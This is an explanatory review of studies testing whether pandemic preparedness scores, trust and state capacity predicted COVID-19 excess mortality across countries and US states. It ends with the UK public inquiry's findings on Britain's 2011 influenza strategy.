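The symbol Σ means the sum over all age groups. The reference death rates come from the United States, so the denominator is the number of people who would have died if everyone in the country had faced the American risk for their age. A ratio above 1 means more people died than that, and a ratio below 1 means fewer did.

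Suppose two imaginary countries each have 10 million people. In one, the reference country, the disease killed 40 per 100,000 people under 65 and 1,000 per 100,000 people aged 65 or over.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People under 65 | 8,000,000 | 9,500,000 |
| People aged 65 or over | 2,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Expected deaths under 65 | 3,200 | 3,800 |
| Expected deaths at 65 or over | 20,000 | 5,000 |
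| Total expected deaths | 23,200 | 8,800 |
| Actual excess deaths | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Excess deaths per 100,000 people | 200 | 150 |
| CMR | 0.86 | 1.70 |

Country A had a third more deaths per person than country B, but did about twice as well after accounting for age structure. If A had the higher preparedness score, preparedness would seem to have failed when judged by crude death rates but to have helped when judged by the age-adjusted ratios.

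The real data showed a similar pattern. Before adjusting for age, the correlation between the Index and excess deaths per head was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. With the CMR, which adjusts for age, it was −0.39. In a regression that held income per person constant, 5 more points on the Index were associated with a CMR 0.21 lower. For country B, that difference would be about 1,850 deaths.

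The correlation of −0.39 is moderate. It accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries, and some countries were far from the trend. The United States had the highest score in the world but only the 41st lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland had three of the four lowest ratios, although Iceland had ranked 58th on the 2019 Index.

The statistical evidence is also a little weaker than it looks. Ledesma and colleagues ran 57 tests, and at the usual threshold chance alone would produce about three positive results. They therefore required a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if no relationship existed) below 0.0009. Their error range for the main result excludes zero even after they widened it to account for the number of tests, but the p-value printed beside it is 0.0015, which is above their threshold.

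### Whose estimates of the dead?

Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with excess death estimates from WHO and *The Economist*, and no longer found the relationship. For every 5 points on the Index, the ratio rose by 0.07 with WHO's estimates and by 0.01 with *The Economist*'s, rather than falling by 0.21 as before. Neither increase differs reliably from zero.

The disagreement is mostly about poor countries. Where the Index score is below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times as high as WHO's. All three groups rely on statistical models to fill the gaps in these countries' death records. Whether preparedness appears to have saved lives depends heavily on how many unrecorded deaths the models estimate.

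Ledesma and colleagues argue for IHME's figures on the grounds that the ratios based on the other two sources rise and fall with recorded COVID-19 deaths, which suggests that those models depend on records known to be incomplete. In Zambia, for example, a study that tested dead bodies found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. This is a fair argument against the lower estimates, but it does not show that IHME's are right. Where data on deaths are missing, a model predicts them from other facts about the country. If those facts include wealth or the quality of health care, the model will tend to assign more deaths to countries with low preparedness scores, which builds in part of the correlation.

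Higher overall scores were not associated with significantly worse outcomes in any of the three sets of estimates. The risk environment, which covers such things as how well a government functions, inequality and infrastructure, was the only category associated with lower mortality in all three.

The researchers declared no competing interests, although three of the eight worked at NTI, which publishes the Index, and the senior author, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped to lead its original edition. To their credit, they reported the null results alongside the other estimates in both the abstract and the text. The publicity on the project's website, GHS Index, was less careful, with an announcement that the "vast majority" of countries with strong capacity had achieved lower mortality than less prepared ones. If scores and ratios followed bell curves, a correlation of −0.39 would mean that the better-prepared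 of two countries picked at random had the lower ratio about 63% of the time.

### Is the score just a measure of wealth?

Rich countries can afford laboratories, hospitals and early vaccines, and they also score well on the Index. Income therefore confounds the comparison, because it affects both a country's score and its deaths. In Goldschmidt's European sample, excess mortality had a correlation of −0.69 with the Index and −0.71 with income per person, so income alone predicted excess mortality about as well as the Index did.

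Ledesma and colleagues included income in their regression, but Dieleman, Murray and colleagues (2024) argued in *Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures* that such studies must "properly account for national income". Joseph Dieleman and Christopher Murray work at IHME, the institute whose death estimates had produced the favourable result. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2024) responded the following month in *Authors' reply to 'assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures'*.

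How a model treats income can change whether preparedness scores appear to predict deaths. An extra $5,000 per person would change health care far more in a poor country than in a rich one, so researchers often use the logarithm of income, which treats each doubling as an equal step. In *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, an analysis of selected countries by age, age-standardised excess mortality falls as the logarithm of income rises, and it may level off among the richest. The 2023 study seems to have used income in plain dollars, although the 2024 study of data completeness used logarithms. The Index's correlation with income per person is only about 0.45, but its correlation with the logarithm of income is nearly 0.7. A model that uses plain dollars can therefore leave some of the effect of wealth in the preparedness score.

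*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) addresses both income and the quality of the death data. It covers only the 59 countries that had published complete monthly deaths from 2015 to 2024. It measures excess deaths as a share of expected deaths, which partly adjusts for age because older populations have more expected deaths. Across all 59 countries, higher preparedness scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association was weak from 2022 to 2024.

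When advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the relationship within each group was not statistically significant in most years. The pooled result came largely from the gap between the groups. Advanced economies had a higher average score (57.9, against 47.4 for emerging ones) and lost fewer people, so a line fitted to all the countries together would slope downwards even if the score made no difference within either group.

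Jang and colleagues concluded that the Index works better as a marker of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries. However, they split 59 countries into two groups, and in groups that small only a strong relationship would be statistically significant, so they could have missed a modest benefit from preparedness. The sample also leaves out most poor countries, where basic capacities are scarcest and might make the most difference.

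*The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) is a scoping review of studies on the Index and national responses to COVID-19, published from 2020 to 2024 and found by searching five databases. Scoping reviews map a field and do not normally combine results into one estimate. Combining these results would be hard to justify anyway, because the studies measured different outcomes at different stages of the pandemic.

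### Plans and capacities, item by item

The overall score is a poor measure of plans, because emergency planning contributed only about 3 of the 100 points in the 2019 edition. Ledesma and colleagues also tested the separate items of the 2021 edition, so plans can be compared with other capacities. In the table, a negative number means countries with a higher score on the item had a lower CMR. The last column gives the change in CMR for each 5-point increase on that item among countries with the same income, with the range of error in brackets.

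| Item | Correlation with CMR | Change in CMR per 5 points, at equal income |
|---|---|---|
| National public health emergency plan | −0.23 | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.01) |
| Planning for non-pharmaceutical measures | −0.24 | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.29 to 0.06) |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 | −0.06 (−0.16 to 0.04) |
| Laboratory strength and quality | −0.14 | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
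| Capacity of clinics, hospitals and care centres | −0.41 | −0.10 (−0.20 to 0.00) |
| Access to communications infrastructure | −0.40 | −0.17 (−0.30 to −0.04) |
| Socioeconomic resilience | −0.51 | −0.23 (−0.35 to −0.11) |
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | −0.21 (−0.32 to −0.10) |

Countries with an emergency plan did somewhat better than countries without one, but the correlation did not meet the stricter threshold for significance, and the difference could be due to chance once income is held constant. Exercising the plan and having emergency operations in place had no significant correlation with mortality. Government effectiveness, the ability to devise policies and carry them out, had the strongest result. It accounted for about 36% of the variation in the ratio, compared with about 5% for having a plan.

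One item had the opposite of the expected correlation. Countries that had completed a JEE or a similar review of their veterinary services had slightly higher ratios (*r* = 0.17). The correlation mostly disappears when income is held constant, so it probably reflects which countries took part in the reviews.

These differences are easy to overinterpret. With about 180 countries, the margin of error on a weak correlation is roughly ±0.14, so the correlations for having a plan and for exercising it could be the same. Crude measures also produce weaker correlations than precise ones, and the plan item, which depends on a few questions about published documents, is cruder than the ratings of government effectiveness.

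The results are also too imprecise to show that plans were useless. Each item is scored from 0 to 100, and the ratio falls by 0.05 for every 5 points. A country with a full score would therefore have a ratio about 1.0 lower than a country with no plan, which is a large difference when the world average was 1.79. But the range of error runs from 2.2 lower to 0.2 higher, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit from having a plan or none.

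### Islands

Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, suspected that islands were obscuring the relationship between scores and deaths. Many small island states have low scores, yet they could keep the virus out by closing their borders. The Index gave no credit for this ability, and its item on trade and travel gave higher marks to countries that had avoided such restrictions.

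Three New Zealand researchers analysed 47 island jurisdictions and 142 others separately in a study published in December 2025. They used age-standardised excess mortality for 2020 and 2021 and adjusted for income and government corruption. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 elsewhere. Higher Index scores predicted fewer deaths in the non-island jurisdictions but had no meaningful relationship with mortality in the islands. For a non-island jurisdiction with 100 excess deaths per 100,000, a score 10 points higher predicted about 27 fewer.

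That figure depends on the starting point because the researchers modeled the cube root of the death rate, to stop a few very high rates from dominating the analysis. In their model, 10 extra points lower the cube root by 0.46. For a country with 100 deaths per 100,000, the cube root falls from 4.64 to 4.18, which corresponds to about 73 deaths per 100,000. Starting from 200 deaths per 100,000, the reduction is about 44. The model explained 48% of the variation among non-island countries, but that includes the contributions of income and corruption.

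The study's preprint, released before peer review, reported that non-island countries with higher Index scores also had better economic growth. A score 5 points higher was associated with an extra 0.55 percentage points of growth in 2020 and 0.45 in 2021. The preprint used the 2021 scores and adjusted only for income. The published version, which used the 2019 scores and also adjusted for corruption, found no robust link with growth in either year. Both versions linked higher scores to fewer deaths. In the preprint, a score 5 points higher was associated with 27 fewer deaths per 100,000. The published model implies about 22 fewer at the average death rate for non-island countries.

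This is the most careful favourable result so far, but it does not settle the argument over death estimates, because its figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME leads. It is unclear whether the finding would hold with WHO's numbers. Being an island is also only a rough measure of what a government did at its borders. Boyd and colleagues counted the United Kingdom as an island, although it let the virus in early and had many deaths.

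### Scores from the middle of the pandemic

Boyd and colleagues switched to the 2019 scores because researchers had compiled the 2021 edition during the pandemic. A country could earn points in 2021 for a laboratory it had built or a plan it had written in response to COVID-19. The 2021 scores could therefore partly reflect how countries responded to the pandemic rather than how prepared they were before it.

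The resulting error could be in either direction. A country that suffered badly in spring 2020 and then invested in testing would have both a high score and many deaths, which would hide any benefit of preparedness. If a capable government controlled the virus and also updated its plans, the benefit would look larger than it was.

Ledesma and colleagues used the 2021 edition for their main analysis but got nearly identical results with the 2019 scores, which largely answers the objection for the overall score. The objection still applies to planning for non-pharmaceutical measures, which has no score from before the pandemic. Its correlation of −0.24 in the table may partly reflect plans that governments wrote after the virus arrived.

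### What a correlation can reveal about a plan

Governments that write pandemic plans tend to have more staff, more money and better administration than those that do not, all of which would help in an epidemic even if nobody used the plan. To isolate the plan's effect, researchers would have to compare countries that are equally well run. Ledesma and colleagues tested each item separately and adjusted only for income, so their figures do not show whether a plan made any difference after accounting for government effectiveness.

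Index items also record whether a plan exists and has certain features, but not whether its assumptions suited a coronavirus or whether ministers followed it. Suppose half of the countries with a plan had a good one that saved many lives, while the other half had an influenza plan that delayed the response and led to as many extra deaths. The correlation between scores and deaths would be close to zero, and a reader might conclude that plans did not matter.

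Comparisons between countries are better at testing broad claims than at showing whether a particular plan helped. The countries ranked first and second both did badly for their wealth, so a high score did not guarantee a good outcome. The comparisons also give little support to the claim from 2020 that preparedness made things worse. That claim relied on incomplete counts and early dates. Judging a particular plan requires tracing what officials did with it in the first weeks of 2020.

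## What predicted outcomes better than the scores

Ledesma and colleagues found in their item-by-item results that government effectiveness predicted COVID-19 mortality much better than having an emergency plan did. Other researchers have compared preparedness scores with a wider set of factors, including trust, corruption and geography. Most found that some of these factors predicted outcomes better than the scores did, but they disagree about which ones.

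### Trust in 177 countries

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. Dieleman and Murray, who later criticized Ledesma and colleagues, co-wrote it.

The researchers looked separately at how many people caught the virus and at the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who died, because a government might be good at preventing infections but bad at treating patients, or the reverse, and a single death rate would not show the difference. They adjusted infection rates for factors such as season, altitude, population density and income, and fatality ratios for factors such as age, body weight, smoking and income. They then tested 28 possible explanations for the remaining differences, one at a time. To allow for the number of tests, they required a p-value below 0.0018.

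The GHS Index, the JEE and their individual components did not predict infections or fatality ratios. Neither did hospital beds or health spending. Countries had fewer infections if their people trusted the government or each other, or if the government was less corrupt. None of these three factors predicted the fatality ratio.

The researchers estimated how many fewer infections the world would have had if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which is at about the 75th percentile. The reduction would have been 12.9% (range 5.7% to 17.8%) for trust in government and 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%) for trust in other people. These figures assume that trust itself causes the difference, which the study was not designed to show.

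The 40% figure makes the relationship sound stronger than it is. Trust in other people accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infections, and most of the variation remained unexplained. Ledesma and colleagues found that the GHS Index accounted for a similar share, 15%, of the variation in age-adjusted deaths, though the two studies measured different outcomes.

The two studies' findings also differ on government effectiveness, which was the strongest predictor for Ledesma and colleagues but had no significant association here. This may be partly because Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues adjusted for the logarithm of income before testing anything else. That adjustment would remove much of what rich, well-run countries have in common, including some of any benefit from preparedness.

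The null result for fatality ratios is weaker evidence than the one for infections. Many countries had no antibody surveys to show how many people had caught the virus, so IHME had to model their fatality ratios. It also modelled their unrecorded deaths. The results for trust held up in nearly all of the study's checks, one of which used only places with antibody surveys.

### The first 500 days

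In *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security (GHS) Index*, Rose, Paterra and colleagues (2021) included preparedness and competing predictors in the same regression. Several of the researchers worked for the organisations that produce the Index. They measured time from each country's first confirmed case to allow for differences in when outbreaks began. They had excess death estimates for 112 to 128 countries, depending on the date.

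The table gives the change in excess deaths per 100,000 people associated with each factor outside the Index. An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

| Factor | By day 100 | By day 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Being an island | −51.0 | −120.6 |
| Perceived corruption, 1 point cleaner on a 100-point scale | −1.9 | −3.7 |
| Social cohesion, 1 point higher | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Social polarisation, 1 point less | −10.7 | −11.5* |
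| Population aged 65 or over, 1 percentage point more | +3.4 | +5.2* |

A country rated 20 points less corrupt than another would therefore have about 75 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 by day 500. Experience of SARS or MERS also predicted fewer deaths for the first 300 days, but the advantage had faded by day 500.

Countries that scored higher on some of the Index's own indicators had more deaths. Each extra point for exercising response plans was associated with 0.32 more deaths per 100,000 at day 100. Countries could score only 0, 50 or 100 on this item, and 73% scored 0. The model predicts 32 more deaths per 100,000 in a country that scored 100 than in one that scored 0. Countries with a safer political environment also had more deaths.

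Rehearsing a plan probably doesn't cause more deaths. Rose and colleagues attribute the result to the crude scoring of exercises, and suspect that countries with better administration recorded more of their deaths. If so, uneven recording could also affect the rest of the regression. The team also chose the 12 Index indicators by discarding the weakest ones until about two-thirds of those left were significant, which tends to make the remaining indicators look more reliable than they are. The findings on corruption and islands are more credible because researchers using other methods found similar results.

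### Separating preparedness from general capacity

Countries with honest courts tend to be rich and to have old populations and high preparedness scores, so the result for any one factor depends on which others a researcher includes. To try to avoid choosing, Brown, Dattilo and Rockey (2025) used Bayesian model averaging in *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19*. Their 45 factors can be combined in about 35 trillion ways, so a computer samples from the combinations and gives more weight to those that fit the data well. A factor's inclusion probability is the total weight of the combinations that contain it.

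The analysis covered 162 countries in 2020, before vaccines made much difference. In the fuller version, the rule of law had an inclusion probability close to 1, and countries where it was stronger had fewer excess deaths. The GHS Index had a probability of almost exactly 1, but countries with higher scores had more excess deaths.

Brown and colleagues suggest that countries at greater risk may have prepared more. Their choice of data could also explain the result, because they used WHO's lower estimates for countries with low scores and stopped at the end of 2020, before the worst of the epidemic in much of eastern Europe. In a model that holds the rule of law constant, a high Index score may mostly reflect how much a government monitors and publishes.

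Accounting for government policies such as stay-at-home orders hardly changed the result for the rule of law. Brown and colleagues infer that well-governed countries carried out similar policies better. This is plausible, but the effect of the policies is hard to isolate because governments also tightened them when deaths rose.

Jang and colleagues (2026) found that the overall score predicted little among countries at a similar level of development. They also tested the Index's six categories together in a model for 2021 that included development status. Only early detection and the risk environment predicted lower excess mortality. Scores typical of advanced economies lowered predicted excess mortality from a baseline of 18.7% to 11.6%, while those typical of emerging economies raised it to 28.3%. The risk environment made the largest contribution.

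The Index's risk environment category therefore already measured the general capacity that predicted outcomes better than the overall score. The overall score diluted this measure with weaker predictors. Jang and colleagues suggest that mortality may fall once a country passes a threshold of capacity, but they fitted straight lines, which cannot show a threshold.

They also found that emerging economies had about 10% more deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, even after subtracting official COVID-19 deaths, while advanced economies had almost no such excess. They interpret this mainly as a sign of disrupted health care, but these extra deaths could equally be unrecorded COVID-19 deaths.

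Nenoff, Habershon and colleagues (2026) extended the structural approach in *Mortality risk during the COVID-19 pandemic is shaped by human development*. They compressed 503 indicators of national development into ten dimensions and used these, with reported cases, vaccination and health risks, to predict excess mortality in 174 countries. The model explained about half of the variation in excess mortality among countries it had not been trained on. Russia and Germany reported broadly similar numbers of cases per person in 2021, but Russia had 46% more deaths than expected and Germany 14%.

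The study concludes that development explains outcomes better than conventional preparedness metrics do. But none of its model's 18 inputs was a preparedness score, so it did not compare the two. It shows that a detailed description of a country's economy and population predicts a good deal about how its pandemic went, but not how much a plan might add.

### American states

States within one country are easier to compare. All American states had the same president, the same national supply of vaccines and similar systems for recording deaths, so differences between national governments cannot explain why some states did better than others. Two indices had scored the states' preparedness before the pandemic. The National Health Security Preparedness Index combines 129 measures. Trust for America's Health, a non-profit, publishes an index with ten indicators.

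Keim and Lovallo (2021), in *Validity of the National Health Security Preparedness Index*, compared the index's scores with excess deaths in the 50 states and Puerto Rico from March to August 2020. They found no significant relationship for the overall score or any of its six domains, but cautioned that this did not prove there was none.

*State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) used more complete data and divided the year into three periods. The table shows how deaths per 100,000 people changed with each extra point on an index. A minus sign means that states with higher scores had fewer deaths, and an asterisk marks statistically significant results.

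| Period of 2020 | Excess deaths, National Index | Excess deaths, Trust for America's Health | Reported deaths, National Index | Reported deaths, Trust for America's Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March to 30 May | +21.1 | +9.9 | +21.7* | +10.7* |
| 31 May to 3 October | −18.5* | −4.3 | −6.1 | +1.6 |
| 4 October to 26 December | −16.8 | −3.8 | −9.6 | −0.9 |

On both indices, higher scores were associated with more excess deaths in the spring but fewer afterward. Boyce thinks the most likely reason is that the virus first hit the Northeast and Midwest, where many states had above-average scores, when doctors knew little about it. He adds that preparedness may have mattered less while almost everyone was locked down, and more once states reopened.

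This also helps explain why Keim and Lovallo found no link. Their six months combined the spring, when prepared states did worse, with most of the second period, when they did better, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Over all three periods, Boyce's figures add up to about 14 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 for each point on the National Index, and 2 more for each point on the other index. A point on the National Index is a large difference, since all the states scored between 5.7 and 7.5. Boyce did not adjust for age, income or anything else, so even the significant results could have other causes. The pattern across the states matches the one Goldschmidt found in Europe.

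In *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs*, Bollyky, Castro and colleagues (2023) followed US states until July 2022 and adjusted death rates for age and existing illness. These ranged from 147 per 100,000 in Hawaii to 581 in Arizona. On average, about 40% of people in a state said they trusted others, and states where that share was about 10 percentage points higher had 12.9% fewer deaths. Access to good health care and more years of education were also associated with lower death rates, and poverty with higher ones. Spending on public health and the number of public health staff had no clear association with deaths.

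Trust in other people predicted outcomes among states as well as among countries, so the international result is less likely to come from differences in national government or in how countries count deaths. But Bollyky, Castro and colleagues warn that the factors are "best viewed as a package" rather than as separate causes, because poverty, fewer years of schooling, poor access to care and, to a lesser extent, low trust occur in the same states.

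### Does trust itself save lives?

People who trust their neighbours may be more willing to wear a mask or stay at home because they expect others to do the same. Trust may also reflect levels of income inequality and corruption, which Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues found were closely correlated with low trust in other people. Because they tested each factor separately, they could not tell whether trust would still matter among countries with similar levels of both. People may also trust a government because it has served them well, so surveys of trust may partly measure the quality of government.

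The pandemic could also have changed trust. Some of the surveys in the 177-country study date from as late as 2021, and people whose government had handled the virus badly may have lost trust in it by then. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoided this problem by using survey answers from 2002 to 2018, and still found lower mortality where trust was higher.

Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, also looked for measures of trust from before the outbreak, for about 35 mostly advanced countries. Up to mid-November 2020, each additional percentage point of trust in government was associated with 7.5 fewer recorded deaths per million people. On its own, trust in government accounted for 22% of the variation in deaths, compared with 10% for trust in other people. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues had found that trust in other people was more important. Casey also found that trust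 became less important as the pandemic went on, and found no sign that authoritarian governments had done better.

*Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that German states with more trust in institutions had fewer excess deaths in the first year, but larger increases from the first year to the second (*r* = 0.55) and from the second to the third (*r* = 0.59). One possible reason is that these states had protected more frail people early on, who died later. The correlations are imprecise because there are only 16 states.

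Trust can even lead people to take fewer precautions. *How Political and Social Trust Can Impact Social Distancing Practices During COVID-19* found that people who trust the government may rely on it and make less effort themselves. Those who trust each other may keep meeting. Casey describes a study of 107 countries in which more trust in other people was associated with worse outcomes.

The evidence is fairly consistent that high-trust places did better in the first year. The Danish comparison assumes that raising trust by a given amount would have prevented a given number of infections, which is much less clear.

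### Do trust and capacity make plans unnecessary?

These studies suggest that trust and state capacity matter, but plans may matter too, because a state may need capacity to use its plan. Suppose half of all countries are well run, and half of the well-run countries and half of the rest have a plan. If plans work only where officials can carry them out, they would help only a quarter of all countries.

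| Excess deaths per 100,000 | With a plan | Without a plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run countries | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Badly run countries | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Average | 130 | 150 | |

Comparing the averages would show that good government saved 120 lives per 100,000 and a plan only 20. Yet in well-run countries, the plan cut deaths by 40%. These studies would mostly miss this because they estimated a separate effect for each factor, rather than testing whether plans had a larger effect in better-run countries.

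Bollyky, Castro and colleagues found a similar pattern for health systems rather than plans. Among states that voted Democratic in 2020, those with more doctors and fewer uninsured people had higher vaccination rates, but Republican-voting states generally showed no such relationship. Doctors and clinics seem to have helped most where people were willing to use them.

"Capacity" can also mean different things. *State capacity impact on COVID-19 mortality in Brazil* (de Araújo and Ferreira, 2024) compared Brazil's health regions in 2020. Mortality was lower where municipalities had formed health consortia and where local health managers had more schooling. It was higher where there were more intensive care units and life-support machines, probably because these are concentrated in big cities. Consortia resemble the coordination arrangements that a pandemic plan is supposed to set up, so part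 of what researchers call capacity may result from earlier planning.

Rose and colleagues compare preparedness to fire safety. An inspector can check that a building has working alarms and that its occupants have practised evacuating, but cannot know whether they will leave when the alarm sounds. If they stay, the alarm was still worth installing. This is a reasonable defence of measuring capacity, but it also makes it hard to refute the claim that preparedness helps, since one can blame any bad outcome on how the public behaved.

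Planning can also help build trust. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues describe how Liberia rebuilt trust during the Ebola epidemic by training youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households every day and identify the sick. A government could write such a scheme into its plan and recruit people in advance. The checklist for African plans already included communication with the public.

These studies, like the comparisons based on the GHS Index alone, did not measure how good a plan was or whether anyone followed it. The American indices are even further from measuring either, because a state could earn points for water security or for having accredited emergency managers.

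## The British influenza strategy: findings of the public inquiry

Britain is the best country for studying both a pandemic plan and how officials used it, because the plan is public and a statutory inquiry could compel officials to hand over documents and testify. Hallett, the inquiry's chair, drew on more than 18,000 documents, over 200 witness statements and testimony from 68 witnesses for her Module 1 report of July 2024. The witnesses testified in 2023, when they knew how the pandemic had turned out and many had their own records to defend, a weakness that the documents from before 2020 do not share.

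### What the 2011 strategy contained

The plan in force in January 2020 was the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011), which the four UK governments developed together after the mild influenza pandemic of 2009. In its worst case, half the population would have symptoms and 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. For the 67 million people living in Britain in 2020, that gives:

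67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The department thought such a severe combination unlikely. It told local planners to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, with perhaps half of them in three weeks. The planners had not underestimated how many people a pandemic could kill. By June 2023, after more than three years that included lockdowns and a vaccination campaign, the official count of British deaths involving COVID-19 was just over 225,000.

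The strategy's five phases were Detection, Assessment, Treatment, Escalation and Recovery. They replaced WHO's numbered phases as triggers for local action, because in 2009 Britain was already well into its first wave when WHO declared a pandemic. Detection would begin with a warning from abroad about a new influenza virus, and Assessment with the first patient in Britain. Health teams would then find cases, ask them to isolate, and give antiviral drugs to the sick and some of their contacts. Once patients appeared with no link to a known case, the country would move to Treatment. If demand then exceeded hospital capacity, it would move to Escalation, in which doctors would ration care.

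Ministers would not decide at any point in this sequence whether to try to stop the epidemic. The Department of Health had already ruled out an attempt, writing that it would be "a waste of public health resources and capacity". Its reasons were specific to influenza. People usually fall ill two or three days after catching it, so the virus would have spread around the world before anyone identified it.

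Drugs were therefore central to the strategy. The government stockpiled two antivirals, oseltamivir and zanamivir, which shorten influenza by half a day to a day if patients take them within two days of falling ill. The department also expected them to prevent some complications and deaths. Models suggested that giving the drugs to everyone in a sick person's household could substantially reduce infections, but only if the whole household received them within 24 hours. The department thought it would be impossible to guarantee this nationwide. A vaccine would take at least four to six months, too long to affect the first wave.

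The department had little faith in other ways of slowing the virus. It cited models in which cutting air travel to Britain by 90% delayed the peak by only one to two weeks, and cutting it by 99.9% delayed it by perhaps two months. It had no plans to close borders, and it considered airport screening ineffective. It found very limited evidence for restricting large gatherings, and thought that such events might help to maintain morale. Public health officials might advise individual schools to close early on, to slow local spread while they learned more about the virus, but the department reserved wider closures for a pandemic with a very high impact. Healthy people would carry on with their normal lives as far as possible.

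The government had legal powers to impose quarantine, and the department named SARS as a threat that might justify them. But for influenza it expected to rely on people following advice voluntarily. Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this policy was deliberate and that the government had reaffirmed it in 2017.

### A gap in the risk assessment

The national risk assessment, which was meant to guide planning, contained only two scenarios for infectious disease in humans. Each was a "reasonable worst case", a severe but plausible version of the event. The table shows the figures Hallett collected from three editions of the assessment.

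| Edition | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: non-fatal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

Officials had no scenario between 1,000 and 750,000 deaths, and none in which a disease other than influenza became a pandemic. They had based the 1,000-death scenario on SARS. In 2013, an expert committee advised that an outbreak of this kind was likely but declined to estimate its probability or impact any further. The health department nevertheless used SARS as its only model.

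Officials also left the effect of any response out of the influenza scenario because they could not predict it, whereas for the other disease they assumed in 2019 that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Neither scenario required anyone to work out what Britain would need if tracing could work but had to cover tens of thousands of cases.

From 2008 to 2019, the assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for this plan but received only interim plans from two public health agencies, a 2003 plan for SARS and a 2014 plan for MERS. She was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

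Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that compiled the assessments. She testified that it lacked the capacity to plan for many different pandemics. A single scenario for a coronavirus pandemic would have filled the most important gap, although her objection to planning for every possibility is fair. Several departments argued that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejected this because SARS and MERS had both occurred within the previous two decades.

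### What Britain had not built

Planners have little reason to prepare to stop a virus if they expect it to spread regardless. Duncan Selbie, who led Public Health England, told the inquiry that the agency's job was to develop a test and pass it to laboratories, mostly in the National Health Service (NHS). The agency tested for surveillance and research, and had never planned to carry out mass testing or tracing. It used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases when describing an outbreak of a dangerous disease.

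Hancock accused Public Health England of refusing to use private laboratories even though it obviously needed them. At a meeting in January 2017, the agency had acknowledged that laboratory capacity might run short in a pandemic. It thought it was unlikely to turn to private companies but did not rule it out, and the question was still unsettled in 2020.

The borders were one example of how confused responsibilities had become. Public Health England, Border Force, local councils, the NHS and the animal health agency all had health duties at ports. A 2017 review found that no document described how they should work together. In November 2019, the health department agreed to a programme that included emergency plans for all significant ports and quarantine facilities, but this work was unfinished when the virus arrived. Hancock said the law added to the confusion because the British government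 controls the border, while health measures there are partly a matter for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

Nobody had worked out what a lockdown would cost either. The economic estimate in the 2011 strategy covered only workers who were absent through illness. If half of all employees each missed 3.5% of the working year, an economy of £1.6 trillion would lose:

£1.6 trillion × 0.5 × 0.035 = £28 billion

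The strategy gave ministers no figures for the cost of restrictions. National output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. Hallett cites an estimate that government spending as a result of COVID-19 will exceed £376 billion, though spending is not directly comparable with lost output.

George Osborne, who ran the Treasury from 2010 to 2016, said that he knew of no western finance ministry that had planned for a population staying at home for months. He said nobody thought such a policy possible until China adopted it. He also argued that a contingency plan is pointless if a country cannot pay for it. This argument has some force, because the government could borrow enough to support wages through a scheme it had not planned. But two experts on health inequality, Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot, testified that Britain had entered the pandemic with depleted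 public services.

Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, said the department lacked the resources to write specific plans for every contingency. Hallett agreed that a prescriptive economic plan would have been of limited use, but thought the Treasury could still have worked with health officials to set out the main options for pandemics of different types and severity.

### Why nobody corrected the strategy

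Britain had so many bodies involved in emergency planning that people at the hearings called charts of them "spaghetti diagrams". The health department led on pandemics and designed the disease scenarios, although a severe pandemic would affect every part of government. The Cabinet Office ran the risk assessment, and the Treasury belonged to a group that was supposed to challenge the economic estimates. This arrangement made it easy for each to think that another had checked the basic assumptions.

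Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each run their own health service, so they could have written their own strategies, but all three adopted the 2011 strategy and its weaknesses.

Experts did keep some of the science up to date. The Department of Health (2011) commissioned reviews of the evidence on antivirals, mass gatherings, face masks and school closures, and published updated versions in 2014, but all of them concerned influenza. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, could not recall a debate about including other diseases in the strategy. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, did not remember anyone advising him to update it. Officials recorded in November 2018, and again a year later, that the strategy needed a "refresh", by which they meant only minor changes.

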